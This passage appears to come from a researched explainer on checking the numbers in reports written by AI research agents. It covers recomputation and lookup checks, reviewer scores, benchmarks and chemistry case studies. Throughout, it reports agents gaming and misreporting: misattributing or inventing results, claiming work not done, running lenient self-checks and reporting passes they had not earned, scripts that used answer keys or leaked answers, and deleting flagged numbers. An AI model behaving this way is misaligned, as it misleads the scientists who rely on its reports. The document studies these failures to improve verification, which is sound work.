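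The audit agent's results in the first two columns are probably too good, because Sonnet and Opus also decided which numbers counted as errors there. The hand-found errors are a fairer test. Recomputation did slightly better than Opus on them but raised more false alarms. Sixteen errors are too few to rank the two with confidence.

More importantly, recomputation and the Opus audit missed different errors. Both of recomputation's misses came from recipes that calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. The Opus audit missed some numbers because it never listed them, and it let some rounding errors pass. For example, the agent printed a figure of about −3.05% as −3.0%, and the audit gave it a 5% chance of being wrong, below the 6% cutoff. Running both checks makes sense for an important report, since an auditor can notice when a recipe calculates the wrong quantity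 and a script checks the last digit every time.

The auditor's instructions also affect its results. When Nguyen and Bagci asked a Sonnet audit agent only to list the wrong numbers, it found four of the 16 and raised no false alarms. When they asked it for a probability for every number, it found nine and raised ten false alarms.

### Why lookup fails in a large repository

A wrong number passes a lookup if it happens to match something, and the chance of this rises quickly with the number of stored values. Suppose a report prints percentages to one decimal, which allows about 1,000 different values, and the repository's results are spread evenly over that range. The chance that a wrong number matches at least one of N stored results is:

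P = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ᴺ

This is about 3% with 30 stored results, 26% with 300, and 95% with 3,000. Real results aren't spread evenly, but that may not lower these percentages, since results often cluster and a wrong number tends to lie close to the right one.

Nguyen and Bagci's repositories held between 3,217 and 579,052 values for each paper. Their lookup software accepted a stored value only if its label, such as a column heading or file name, shared a word with the sentence containing the number or the sentence before it. To test the software, they shifted every decimal in the ten papers, usually by 2.0, and traced both the real and shifted numbers. The software found a match for 94.8% of the real numbers and 91.2% of the shifted ones. When they required a match to be better than nearby fake values, the share of shifted numbers that passed fell to 1.2%, but the share of real ones also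 fell, to 7.4%.

A lookup can also accept a real value that is attributed to the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* reports that a check that only looked for the value in the files accepted 87–95% of misattributed numbers.

The false alarms, by contrast, occur because agents that revise a paper often calculate new averages, intervals and breakdowns that nobody had stored. In a separate test on realistic edits, more than eight in ten of the numbers that the lookup flagged came from correct new analyses, and fewer than one in ten were errors. When Yang and colleagues ran VeriLoop's search on 18 new, sound reports, it falsely flagged only two of 289 decimals, presumably because the agents that wrote them mostly copied values from the logs.

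So lookup is still useful when the list of stored values is short, each value has a clear label, and the report copies more values than it calculates, as with the docking scores for A, B and C. It is less useful for a campaign with thousands of DFT energies, where the agent's report will mostly give differences and averages.

### Where to put the check

A check can catch errors only if it is run. Nguyen and Bagci tested this on 24 drafts from eight repositories, planting up to six errors in each and 138 in total. In most drafts, four of the errors made the paper's own method look 6–13% better, and two were small changes to the last digit of a number. A Sonnet 5.5 agent then revised each draft in response to a critical review, and Nguyen and Bagci counted the planted errors that remained.

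They repeated this with seven arrangements. In one, the prompt explained the rules and offered the check as an optional command. In another, software refused edits at random and told the agent to make sure its numbers were right, but the software didn't check them. This tested whether a refusal alone makes an agent more careful. The turns in the table are the steps the writing agent took.

| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Turns per paper |
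|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check offered in the prompt | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Opus audit at the end | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the auditor |
| Automatic check, message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic check, wrong edits refused | 0 | 19.9 |
| Software fills in each number from its recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

Offering the agent the check made almost no difference, even with the same rules and software as in the automatic versions. A message after each edit worked as well as a refusal and took less than half as many turns, because the agent didn't keep retrying. For a report with many results, the last arrangement may be the most convenient. The agent writes a placeholder and the software fills in the number, so rerunning the calculation and rebuilding the report replaces any stale value.

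The zeros show only that the agent would correct a number once it had the right value. Every planted error was on a number that already had a working recipe, so the software was bound to detect it. Under the automatic check, the agent corrected all 96 flattering errors, even though each correction went against a note from the "lead author" telling it not to weaken the headline results. That is reassuring, but a sentence in a prompt is mild pressure compared with training that rewards a model for good results.

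The audit at the end left only three errors across all 24 papers, and its difference from the early automatic check was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both ran without the agent having to ask, so the evidence is stronger for making a check automatic than for making it early. But the early check uses fewer resources and didn't introduce errors into any correct numbers, whereas the audit led the agent to change 14 correct numbers. Thirteen of those changes came from a single dispute in one paper about which models to count.

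Other writing agents behaved differently when the check was optional. Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 planted errors per paper and Opus 5.5 left none, but both took at least five times as many turns as Sonnet. Nguyen and Bagci didn't run these two models without any check, so the models may have been more thorough regardless of the optional check. With the automatic check, neither left any errors, partly because Opus deleted seven of its 46 planted numbers instead of correcting them. Someone should check whether the report needed any of the deleted numbers.

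The recipes also made Sonnet write less. It added about 31 new numbers per paper without the rules and 10 to 13 with them. Nguyen and Bagci consider this a good tradeoff. It probably is when the omitted numbers are padding, but a chemist who asked for a table of 30 energies should check that all 30 are there.

The check itself uses no language model. Rechecking a whole paper took about a second or less for six of the eight repositories, and about 10 and 80 seconds for the two with large raw files. An 80-second check can cause a problem because Claude Code by default stops waiting after 60 seconds and carries on as if nothing were wrong. In early runs, the check also failed silently when the agent changed folders or edited the paper from a command shell. Nguyen and Bagci fixed both faults and added a log. Typing a wrong number on purpose at the start of a session is an easy way to confirm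 the check is running.

PaperAnchor can also run when someone saves a new version of the paper to its repository. This catches any recipe that changed after its number passed, and it checks numbers that a human co-author edits by hand against the same rules.

### Why a review score is not enough

Some writing systems instead have a reviewer model score the draft. The agent then revises it, and the system keeps the revision if the score doesn't fall. This would guard against wrong numbers only if they lowered the score.

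Nguyen and Bagci tested this with 60 recent machine-learning papers. They changed five numbers in each to contradict the rest of the paper, and asked three models for a review and a score from 0 to 100. In another version, they removed the experiments section and every table.

| Reviewer model | Reviews that quoted a wrong number | Drop in score with five wrong numbers | Drop in score with no experiments or tables | Typical difference between two reviews of the same paper |
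|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91 of 98 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92 of 100 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 of 100 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

The reviewers nearly always quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, while only 6–14% of reviews of the unaltered papers quoted one of the same values. Yet the scores hardly changed. For Haiku and Sonnet, five wrong numbers lowered the score by less than the ordinary variation between two reviews of an unchanged paper. A single wrong number lowered it by less than one point with every model. Haiku's scores barely changed even when the evidence was removed.

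The first column may overstate what the reviewers understood, because a reviewer can quote a number without recognising that it's wrong. In a pilot, models that saw the original and the altered paper side by side preferred the original in 88–94% of cases. But an agent in a revision loop normally has only one version reviewed at a time.

The placement test gave the same result. Fresh reviews of the revised papers averaged between 26 and 27.5 points in every arrangement, whether the papers still had three planted errors or none. Keeping whichever draft scores higher therefore does little to select the correct one. If a team already uses a reviewer model, the useful part is the text of the review, which the writing agent should have to answer point by point.

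### Google's Science One Framework

Google's system also makes the writing agent cite a source for each number, but it compares the number with a stored value instead of recalculating it. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes how the agent ties every factual claim to a particular file before it writes the paper. A claim verifier then compares the finished draft with those files, and the system releases the paper only after resolving the serious discrepancies. The claims include citations, method descriptions and conclusions as well as numbers, so the framework covers much more of a paper than PaperAnchor does.

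A number's tag points to one line of the experiment log, so the software has one place to look instead of thousands. This avoids the main weakness of lookup. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), the fuller account of the system, reports that 627 of 639 numerical claims in 15 papers matched their log lines. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as a memory size that the software mistook for a result.

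However, the verifier accepts any number within 5% of the logged one. The 84.8 in Nguyen and Bagci's example is 3.6% above 81.8421, so it would pass. For compound C's docking score of −8.57, 5% is 0.43 kcal/mol, more than twice the gap between C and B, so the verifier could accept a number that reversed their ranking. A 98% pass rate under this rule is evidence that the agent cited suitable log lines, but not that it copied the numbers accurately. Applying PaperAnchor's rounding rule to Google's tags would presumably fix this for copied values with almost no extra work.

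Meng and colleagues also ran a separate audit that goes further than a recipe by rerunning the submitted program and comparing the new score with the one in the paper, allowing at least 1% for random variation. All 12 of their own papers that they could test matched. For each of four other systems, between 5 and 11 of 12 papers matched. In one mismatch, a paper reported 25.39, but its submitted program scored 22.79. The higher number came from another run, so a lookup would have found it in the files.

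Rerunning the program is practical for these papers because each one reports a score that a fixed evaluation program can recalculate. A DFT study could do the same for a few important energies, but hardly all of them. Meng and colleagues tested the audit only on computer-systems problems and didn't measure how many errors it missed. Google describes the framework as an experimental prototype that isn't ready for production use.

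### When the recipe answers a different question

The worst error that PaperAnchor misses is the neighbouring-quantity error, where a number matches the data but measures a different quantity from the one intended. In one draft, an agent reported 14 data series. The number passed because the recipe counted 14 entries, but two were variants of others, and the sentence should have given the number of distinct series, which was 12.

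The recipe for bending compound C could fail in the same way. If the report gives 3.1 kcal/mol as the energy needed to bend C in water, the recipe still returns 3.129 and the number passes, although neither DFT calculation included water. A reader might catch this error by comparing the sentence with the one-line description, which doesn't mention water. PaperAnchor doesn't make that comparison, but a judge model could, and Nguyen and Bagci suggest this as a next step. They also recommend running a strong audit occasionally to check meaning, while recomputation checks the values at every edit.

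The auditor should do its own calculation before it sees the recipe. In an earlier audit, Sonnet could read the recipes and reported 40 errors. Nguyen and Bagci then had those 40 numbers audited again without the recipes, and the verdict changed on 17. In about ten of the 17, the first auditor had followed a recipe that calculated the wrong quantity, and so had marked as wrong a number that may have been right. Human reviewers should also calculate first, because they may find a neat piece of code just as persuasive.

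Stale values can also pass the check. If the recipe for B's docking score opens the file from the shorter search, it returns −8.12, and the report's −8.12 passes even though the longer search gave −8.38. The old file hasn't changed since the snapshot, so no rule forbids opening it. The provenance record has to mark which run is current in a form the software can read. A pipeline could then reject any recipe that opens a file from a superseded run.

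Nguyen and Bagci tested only on machine-learning papers and only with models from Anthropic's Claude family. Machine-learning results are often counts or averages over tidy data files. A chemistry recipe may have to find an energy in a long text log, choose the final value from dozens of intermediate ones and convert its units. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a recipe that runs without errors but returns the wrong number. Both the false-alarm rate and the share of errors that pass could therefore be higher in chemistry. A team can estimate its own rates as Nguyen and Bagci did, by drawing a random sample of numbers from its agents' reports, including ones that passed, and recalculating them by hand.

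## Real numbers attached to the wrong claim

A number can be in the agent's files and still be false in the sentence where the agent puts it. Suppose the chemist extends the docking job. She has the agent dock a known inhibitor of the enzyme for comparison, which scores −8.02 kcal/mol. She also has it dock C into a related enzyme that a drug should leave alone, where C scores −6.90. The report then contains these four sentences:

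| Sentence in the report | What the number really is | Correct number |
|---|---|---|
| "C scored −8.38 in the longer search." | B's score in that search (wrong row) | −8.57 |
| "B scored −8.12 in the longer search." | B's score in the shorter search (wrong run) | −8.38 |
| "C scored −8.57 in the related enzyme." | C's score in the original enzyme (wrong dataset) | −6.90 |
| "The known inhibitor scored −7.21." | A's score (wrong baseline) | −8.02 |

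All four pass a value lookup, because every number is in the files. The wrong baseline makes C look 1.36 kcal/mol better than the known inhibitor, when the real margin is 0.55. The wrong dataset makes C look as likely to bind the related enzyme as the intended one, so the chemist might drop a good candidate. Recomputation also misses these errors if the recipe reads the wrong entry.

### A benchmark of 135 papers

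The best evidence on how often agents do this starts with *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which nine agents wrote follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing, computational chemistry and materials science. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, contributed 15 unpublished ideas for extending their own work. Each agent attempted all 15, producing 135 papers with their code and logs.

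The scientists also said what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into a task description and a rubric, which is a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and the scientists then corrected the drafts with 112 edits. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, graded every paper four times. A paper met a criterion if at least three of the four verdicts were a pass, and it had to meet every criterion at three gates:

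- **Integrity:** the reported numbers trace to the logs, the described method matches the code, and so on.
- **Completeness:** the paper comes with all the required files and records.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the conditions that the scientist set.

Only 21 papers passed the integrity gate. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. One paper was complete, and none met the scientist's conditions, so none passed all three gates.

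The integrity gate is strict, because a paper fails if it misses a single criterion. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough, GPT-6 Astra would have 13 passes out of 15, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 would have nine each. The other six agents would still have none, so strictness doesn't explain their results.

GPT-6 Astra was also grading its own papers, so it may have favoured them. *Beyond fabrication*, which reanalysed the benchmark, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 at the integrity gate, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Papers by OpenAI's agents had the fewest failures under both judges, so their lead probably isn't due to favouritism, but the number of passes depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues compared their grading with the scientists' own opinions, and it matched all 41 judgements on whether a paper had achieved its goal. That comparison didn't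 cover whether the numbers matched the files.

Of the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 described something different from what the code did, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. Many papers failed in more than one way. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the agents' working records and found overly lenient self-checks in 58. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 had to test a quantum-simulation method on four problems with two chip layouts. On one layout, it skipped the runs for the two problems that needed the most computation and filled the gaps with results from a different version of the method, which it argued would behave identically there. The agent noted the substitution in its log, and the numbers may well be right, but they were not results from the version being tested.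 Its final check covered only the other layout, yet it reported a pass for both.

Claude Fable 5 made a similar mistake when it built its list of expected runs from the launch script instead of its original plan. The script had left out four planned runs, but the check still reported 41 of 41 complete.

### Where the unsupported numbers came from

An agent that invents results calls for more distrust than one that copies from the wrong row. To find out which was happening, the researchers behind *Beyond fabrication* took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and compared them by hand with the agents' files. They set aside 45 that were settings or otherwise not results. The other 211 were as follows:

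| Label | Numbers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable: a stored result gives this value for the quantity described | 158 | 75% |
| Wrong source: the value is in the files, but only for something else | 47 | 22% |
| Not found: no stored result supports the value | 6 | 3% |

By this count, 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were real values attached to the wrong claim. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that software had already certified as traceable, and after correcting for that, the researchers put the share at 81%. The six missing numbers weren't clearly invented, since some were quoted from earlier literature and others seem to be calculations the agent did while writing and never saved.

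The misattributed numbers fell into several patterns, with one example of each here:

| What the paper reported | What the value was in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity (closeness to the intended quantum state) of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline's fidelity |
| An average over three random seeds | The result from one seed |
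| An error of 0.144 for a control | The error of another model in the comparison |
| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum gates | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A setting in a configuration file |

The timing and the configuration setting seem to match 1.57 only by coincidence. An agent is unlikely to have copied a number of seconds into a sentence about quantum gates. It more likely got the number somewhere else.

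Chance matches are a problem for the 81% figure. The researchers also tested slightly altered numbers, and about 87% of them matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have matched something, and the labellers would have put it under "wrong source". If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, we would still expect about 46 to match by chance, compared with the 50 that actually matched.

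The log lines that the values matched are better evidence of misattribution. The researchers report that only a few values matched unrelated lines, such as timings, and that the rest came from a neighbouring run, model or statistic. Even this evidence is imperfect, because their software showed labellers the matches that shared the most words with the sentence, so some chance matches would have looked related. Agents clearly do misattribute numbers, but 81% is probably too high.

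### How the checker traces a number

The researchers also automated the tracing with a deterministic checker, whose thresholds they had fixed before anyone labelled the numbers by hand. It works in five steps:

1. It extracts each decimal, percentage and number in scientific notation from the paper, along with the words around it. For a table, these are the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files with their labels, such as a column heading or a line in a log. It ignores code, notes and the paper itself.
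3. It finds the stored values that round to the reported number, leaving out long lists of raw data.
4. It scores each match by how many words its label shares with the text around the reported number.
5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are numbers that differ slightly from the reported one.

The word score is:

Score = shared words / √(words in the text or the label × words in the text)

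The checker certifies a number if its best match scores at least 0.12 and every decoy scores lower. For example, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The best match, 0.87487, was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38. Decoys such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 scored lower, so the checker certified the number. The 0.1000 in the table above matched 24 stored values, but the best match, the configuration setting, scored only 0.11.

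Decoys also make it possible to measure false acceptance without any human labels. The researchers tested one more decoy for each number, which played no part in the checker's decision. For 0.8749 it would be 0.8756. The decoy is wrong by design, so whenever the checker certifies it, that is a false acceptance. They compared the full checker with simpler versions:

| Rule | Accepted, of 211 labelled numbers | Traceable among those | Decoys accepted |
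|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 87.4% |
| Word score only | 103 | 95 | 18.9% |
| Decoy test only | 120 | 104 | 3.8% |
| Word score and decoy test | 85 | 78 | 1.3% |

Adding the decoy test to the word score removed only one of the eight wrong numbers in the labelled sample, and it also removed 17 correct ones. The test is still useful if an agent might invent numbers, because it cuts the share of decoys accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%.

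However, the full checker accepted seven of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 13%, which is ten times the 1.3% rate for decoys. A team that tests its checker only with decoys would greatly underestimate how often it accepts misattributed numbers.

The sentence "C scored −8.38 in the longer search" could pass the check even though −8.38 is B's score. Suppose the text around the number contains the words "compound", "C", "docking", "score", "longer" and "search", and B's label in the file differs only in the letter. The text and the label share five words out of seven, so the score is 5 / √(7 × 6), or 0.77. None of the decoys, from −8.28 to −8.48, matches anything in the file. The checker would therefore certify B's score as C's. It would skip the entry for C, whose label fits perfectly, because the value there is −8.57.

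An obvious addition would be to find the stored entry whose label best fits the sentence, regardless of its value, and flag the number in the sentence if it doesn't match that entry's value. The researchers didn't test this, but it seems worth trying because chemistry files often have many rows that differ only in a compound's name.

The checker also fails to certify many correct numbers. The researchers examined 37 such cases. In 13, the checker had found the right entry, but its score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. In 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one. In the other six, the decoys matched just as well, as happens in a dense grid of similar results. A DFT convergence test, whose energies may differ only in their last digits, would presumably often have this problem.

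Comparing meanings instead of exact words certified fewer numbers. A language model's measure of similarity, tuned to a similar precision, certified 21 numbers in a test where the original word score had certified 57. The researchers think this is because file labels depend on exact terms. Labels ending in "std" and "mean" are close in meaning but refer to different numbers.

### Adding a judge model

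The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human labellers: the sentence, the three best matches and the labelling guide. Claude accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with 49% for the checker. The checker's figure falls to about a third after correction for the extra certified numbers in the sample. But Claude also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, meaning that the value was real but came from the wrong place.

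The two work better together. On 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, their published totals imply this breakdown:

| Verdict | Numbers | Traceable | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| Only the checker accepted | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the judge accepted | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Neither accepted | 22 | 3 | 19 |

When the checker and the judge both accepted a number, it was almost always right. When the judge objected to a number the checker had certified, the judge was right all five times. Five cases is a small sample, but it suggests running the judge on certified numbers as well as uncertified ones.

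### A report with 100 numbers

Across these papers, the checker certified about 23% of the results it evaluated. In a typical report with 100 such numbers, it would therefore certify 23 and leave 77 for a person. If the judge's verdicts on each group split as they did in the test above, the 100 numbers would divide roughly like this:

| Verdict | Numbers | Unsupported among those |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 21 | Fewer than 1 |
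| Only the checker accepts | 2 | 2 |
| Only the judge accepts | 53 | 11 |
| Neither accepts | 24 | 20 |

With the checker alone, the chemist has 77 numbers to look up. About 46 of them are fine, so treating all 77 as false would be a bad mistake. If she instead accepts only the numbers that both approve, she has 79 to look up and misses hardly any errors.

She could save a lot of time by trusting the judge and reading only the 26 numbers it rejected. She would find about 22 errors, but about 11 wrong numbers would stay in the report. A sensible compromise is to start with those 26 and then check as many of the other 53 as she can, beginning with the ones that support the report's main claims.

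The share of numbers the checker certifies depends heavily on which agent wrote the report. The researchers ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers, and the average share was 76% for GPT-6 Astra, 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. In a report with 100 numbers, a person would have about 24 left to check if GPT-6 Astra wrote it, and about 92 if Claude Fable 5 did. The GPT-6 Astra figure is rough because it comes from only four papers with 113 numbers between them.

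Claude Opus 5.5's papers scored about as well on integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers. The rubric has only two or three criteria per paper on tracing numbers, so the researchers hypothesize that the judge looked mainly at headline results, which Opus 5.5 usually got right. They also found that some of the uncertified numbers were correct but appeared in crowded sentences, while others were values that Opus 5.5 had worked out as it wrote.

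The checker skips whole numbers, so none of these estimates covers them. One paper reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine, and the checker would not have caught the error.

### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

Tracing a number back to its source is hard mainly because nobody recorded the link when the agent wrote the sentence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that agents should record, as they work, which evidence supports each claim, much as Google's system does with its tags.

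Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a company that runs a platform for discussing papers, led a similar but much larger experiment. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories did research and reviewed one another's work. They wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), they also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them.

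The ledger made the numbers easy to audit. Other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is a much better result than in the 135 papers, though agents may report headline findings more carefully than the rest. Maier gives no rate for wrong links in the ledger, so it's unclear how many of the 1.92 million numbers were misattributed.

A link to a file also can't show that the code behind the file did what the study claimed. An agent editing the community's journal read the code of three submissions and found a serious gap in each. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. One prompt gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. In the last case, the output file would contain the correct answers, and a ledger entry pointing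 to it would be accurate.

The editor's warning prompted another agent to audit its own submission, and it found leaked benchmark answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the study. Checking the 91.7% against its source file might not have revealed the leak, because the two could have matched.

Agents also misinterpreted numbers they had copied correctly. At one point they plotted thousands of errors from a service that was refusing their requests and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect.

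Running new tests on the data caught more than recalculating the old numbers did. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from the journal's referees into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion. A ledger makes such tests much easier, because whoever writes the script knows which file to open, but it can't do the testing by itself.

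## Scientific errors that leave every number matching its file

A report can pass all the checks described so far and still be scientifically wrong. The agent may have chosen an unsuitable method, processed sound results wrongly, or drawn a conclusion stronger than the results support. A team needs other ways to find these errors.

### A method that doesn't suit the question

Some of the best examples come from *El Agente Quntur*, in which Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested their own agent system, Quntur, against Claude Code. Quntur is a team of 58 specialised agents that run ORCA, a quantum-chemistry program. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Code had basic instructions for ORCA and could search the web. Each system attempted each of 17 tasks five times. Quntur averaged 90.5 points out of 100 and Claude Code averaged 61.7. The table shows seven of the tasks.

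| Task | Quntur | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which excited formaldehyde gives off light | 99 | 23 |
| Vibrations of water and heavy water | 100 | 79 |
| Most stable shapes of serine, an amino acid | 92 | 74 |
| NMR shifts of two fluorinated benzenes | 89 | 55 |
| Acidity of acetic acid | 86 | 69 |
| Barrier to chloride attacking methyl chloride | 82 | 57 |
| Points where electronic states of ethylene cross | 68 | 45 |

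Quntur's developers ran this comparison and wrote the tasks and marking schemes. They also gave Claude Code no specialised chemistry instructions, so a general agent with better instructions might do better. They explain why both systems lost marks, and these explanations are more useful than the totals.

In the acidity task, the agents had to calculate the pKa of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. The measured value is about 4.8, and each additional unit means a tenfold weaker acid. Claude Code always represented the water with a general-purpose model called CPCM, which gave values of about 13 to 15. At 13, acetic acid would be over a hundred million times weaker than it is. One pKa unit corresponds to 1.36 kcal/mol at room temperature, so the calculated energies were off by 11 to 14 kcal/mol. The program ran normally, and a report of "13" would match its output.

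The developers say the literature favours SMD, a different water model, for this kind of problem. Four of Quntur's runs used SMD, but their main pKa results were still between 8.5 and 11.7. One of the four also calculated the pKa by another route and got 21.9, a disagreement that should have stopped the report. Quntur nevertheless averaged 86 points on this task, because most of the marks are for a defensible procedure. Its overall score of 90.5 therefore doesn't mean about 90% of its answers were right.

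The formaldehyde task shows how a calculation can converge on the wrong structure. Formaldehyde is normally flat, but it bends into a shallow pyramid when excited. Claude Code started from an exactly flat molecule, where symmetry cancels any force out of the plane, so the optimisation converged on a flat structure. Calculating the vibrational frequencies reveals the problem, because an imaginary frequency means the energy would fall if the atoms moved along that vibration. None of Claude Code's five runs did this calculation for the excited molecule. Three of Quntur's runs found that the flat shape was unstable, nudged the atoms and optimised again. Ordinary code can check for imaginary frequencies, so a pipeline could require this test for every structure reported as stable.

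### Choosing the electrons that matter

Many DFT calculations start from a single arrangement of the electrons. In some excited molecules and metal compounds, several arrangements matter at once, so chemists use multireference methods. These treat a chosen set of electrons and orbitals (the regions electrons can occupy), called the active space, in more detail. Leaving out an important orbital may make the answer badly wrong, but including too many makes the calculation impractical.

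In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, Lee and Rondinelli (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 5 make these choices while calculating the energies needed to excite 84 molecules. They compared its results with 558 reference values from the QUESTDB database and counted a result only if they could verify that it described the same transition as the reference.

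| What the agent could use | Transitions matched, of 558 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA manual and a literature database | 139 (24.9%) | 0.373 eV |
| The same, plus a decision ladder | 246 (44.1%) | 0.339 eV |
| Full details of the published calculations | 378 (67.7%) | 0.023 eV |

The decision ladder is a written guide to failures and how to fix them. One rule covers runs that converge on the wrong state. During a calculation, the program can gradually replace an orbital in the active space with a different one. The number of orbitals stays the same, so the agent has to check each orbital's composition to notice the swap.

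The ladder helped most with states in which an electron spreads far from the molecule, raising the matches from 6 to 57 out of 124. For transition metals, it raised them only from 9 to 10 out of 48. It didn't make the answers more accurate. On the 109 transitions the agent matched both with and without the ladder, the average error was 0.268 eV with it and 0.242 eV without it. Errors of this size matter because a shift of 0.34 eV is enough to move a predicted absorption from green light to blue.

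Most failures came from a poor active space or from uncertainty about which state the agent had found. Even with full details of the published calculations, the agent missed 180 transitions, running out of attempts on 117 and producing incorrect solutions for 51.

The agent also overlooked a difference between two programs. When the program behind the reference values calculates several states together, it gives them equal weight, while ORCA divides the weight among groups of states. For 56 states, the agent used weights that differed from the reference, and the error averaged 45 meV. For the 22 states where it corrected the weights, the error averaged 8 meV. The ladder described this difference, but no software enforced the correction. Ordinary code could have compared the weights before each run.

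The agent also kept a decision log for each molecule, which it could add to but not rewrite. It had to record whether each choice rested on a published precedent, a rule from the ladder or its own chemical judgement. If it overruled a precedent, it had to give a reason that somebody could check against the output.

This record separates choices with a precedent from guesses, and it shows that guessing was not the main problem. Without the ladder, the agent found close precedents for all but four molecules but matched only a quarter of the transitions. A citation in the log is therefore weak evidence that the choice was right. Outsiders can't yet examine the individual decisions because Lee and Rondinelli's paper still has a placeholder instead of a link to the log.

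### Wrong arithmetic after a sound calculation

Programs often don't print the quantity a chemist wants, so the agent has to calculate it from their output. In one of Quntur's runs on toluene, the agent got the sign of the electron affinity wrong. This is the energy a molecule releases when it takes up an extra electron:

Electron affinity = E(neutral molecule) − E(molecule with an extra electron)

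The run's energies give −2.91 eV, so toluene is less stable with the extra electron. The agent reported a positive value, which would mean toluene readily accepts an extra electron. Subtracting the energies in the wrong order produces this mistake, and recomputing the value would not reveal it if the recipe used the same wrong order.

The agent also reversed the signs of toluene's Fukui functions, which chemists use to predict where a molecule will react. For attack by an electron-rich partner, the formula for each atom is:

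f⁺ = electrons on the atom after the molecule gains one − electrons on it before

The atom with the largest f⁺ is the likeliest target. Quntur's results for another molecule, methyl vinyl ketone, show what reversing the sign would do to a ranking:

| Atom | Correct f⁺ | Rank | f⁺ with the sign reversed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer carbon of the carbon–carbon double bond | 0.296 | 1 | −0.296 | 4 |
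| Carbon bonded to oxygen | 0.217 | 2 | −0.217 | 3 |
| Oxygen | 0.140 | 3 | −0.140 | 2 |
| Inner carbon of the double bond | 0.051 | 4 | −0.051 | 1 |

With the sign reversed, the least likely of these four targets ranks first. An agent could easily reverse the sign by subtracting charges instead of electron counts, because electrons are negatively charged. Adding up f⁺ over all the atoms would catch the error, because the molecule gains exactly one electron and the sum must therefore be 1, not −1.

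The methyl vinyl ketone study also contains a smaller inconsistency. The agent's plan defines softness, a measure of how easily a molecule's electrons shift, as 1 divided by hardness. The hardness was 5.07 eV, which gives a softness of 0.197, but the agent reported 0.099. Chemists use two definitions of softness that differ by a factor of two, and the agent seems to have switched between them. The ranking of the atoms stays the same, but the discrepancy could mislead anyone who compares 0.099 with a value from another paper.

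Other errors came from the wrong reference state. An NMR shift is roughly the shielding of a reference compound minus the shielding of the atom. Four of Claude Code's runs and one of Quntur's left out at least one reference compound. Because the atom's shielding is subtracted, treating shieldings as shifts reverses the order of the atoms.

Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues deducted marks when an agent measured the barrier for chloride attacking methyl chloride from the separate reactants instead of the loose complex they form first. That deduction is debatable, because the task didn't specify a starting point and chemists use both. An agent should at least report which one it used.

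An agent can also analyse the wrong set of results. The serine task required calculating what share of the molecules has each shape, and four of Quntur's runs counted some shapes more than once. If two shapes are equally stable, each has a share of 50%, but listing one twice raises its share to 67%, even though every energy is correct. Several of Claude Code's reports had the opposite problem, describing how the pKa of acetic acid changes as water molecules are added even though some of the calculations had failed or were missing.

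### A unit error that nearly doubled an effect

In *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI*, Hashimoto and Tomai (2026) had agents analyse a database of published measurements on thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. Researchers rate these materials by zT, a property called Z multiplied by the absolute temperature. In six of the 12 analyses that predicted zT, the agents had stored some values of Z as zT. For one sample at 231 K, they stored the Z value, 0.00266 per kelvin, instead of the correct zT of 0.00266 × 231 = 0.61.

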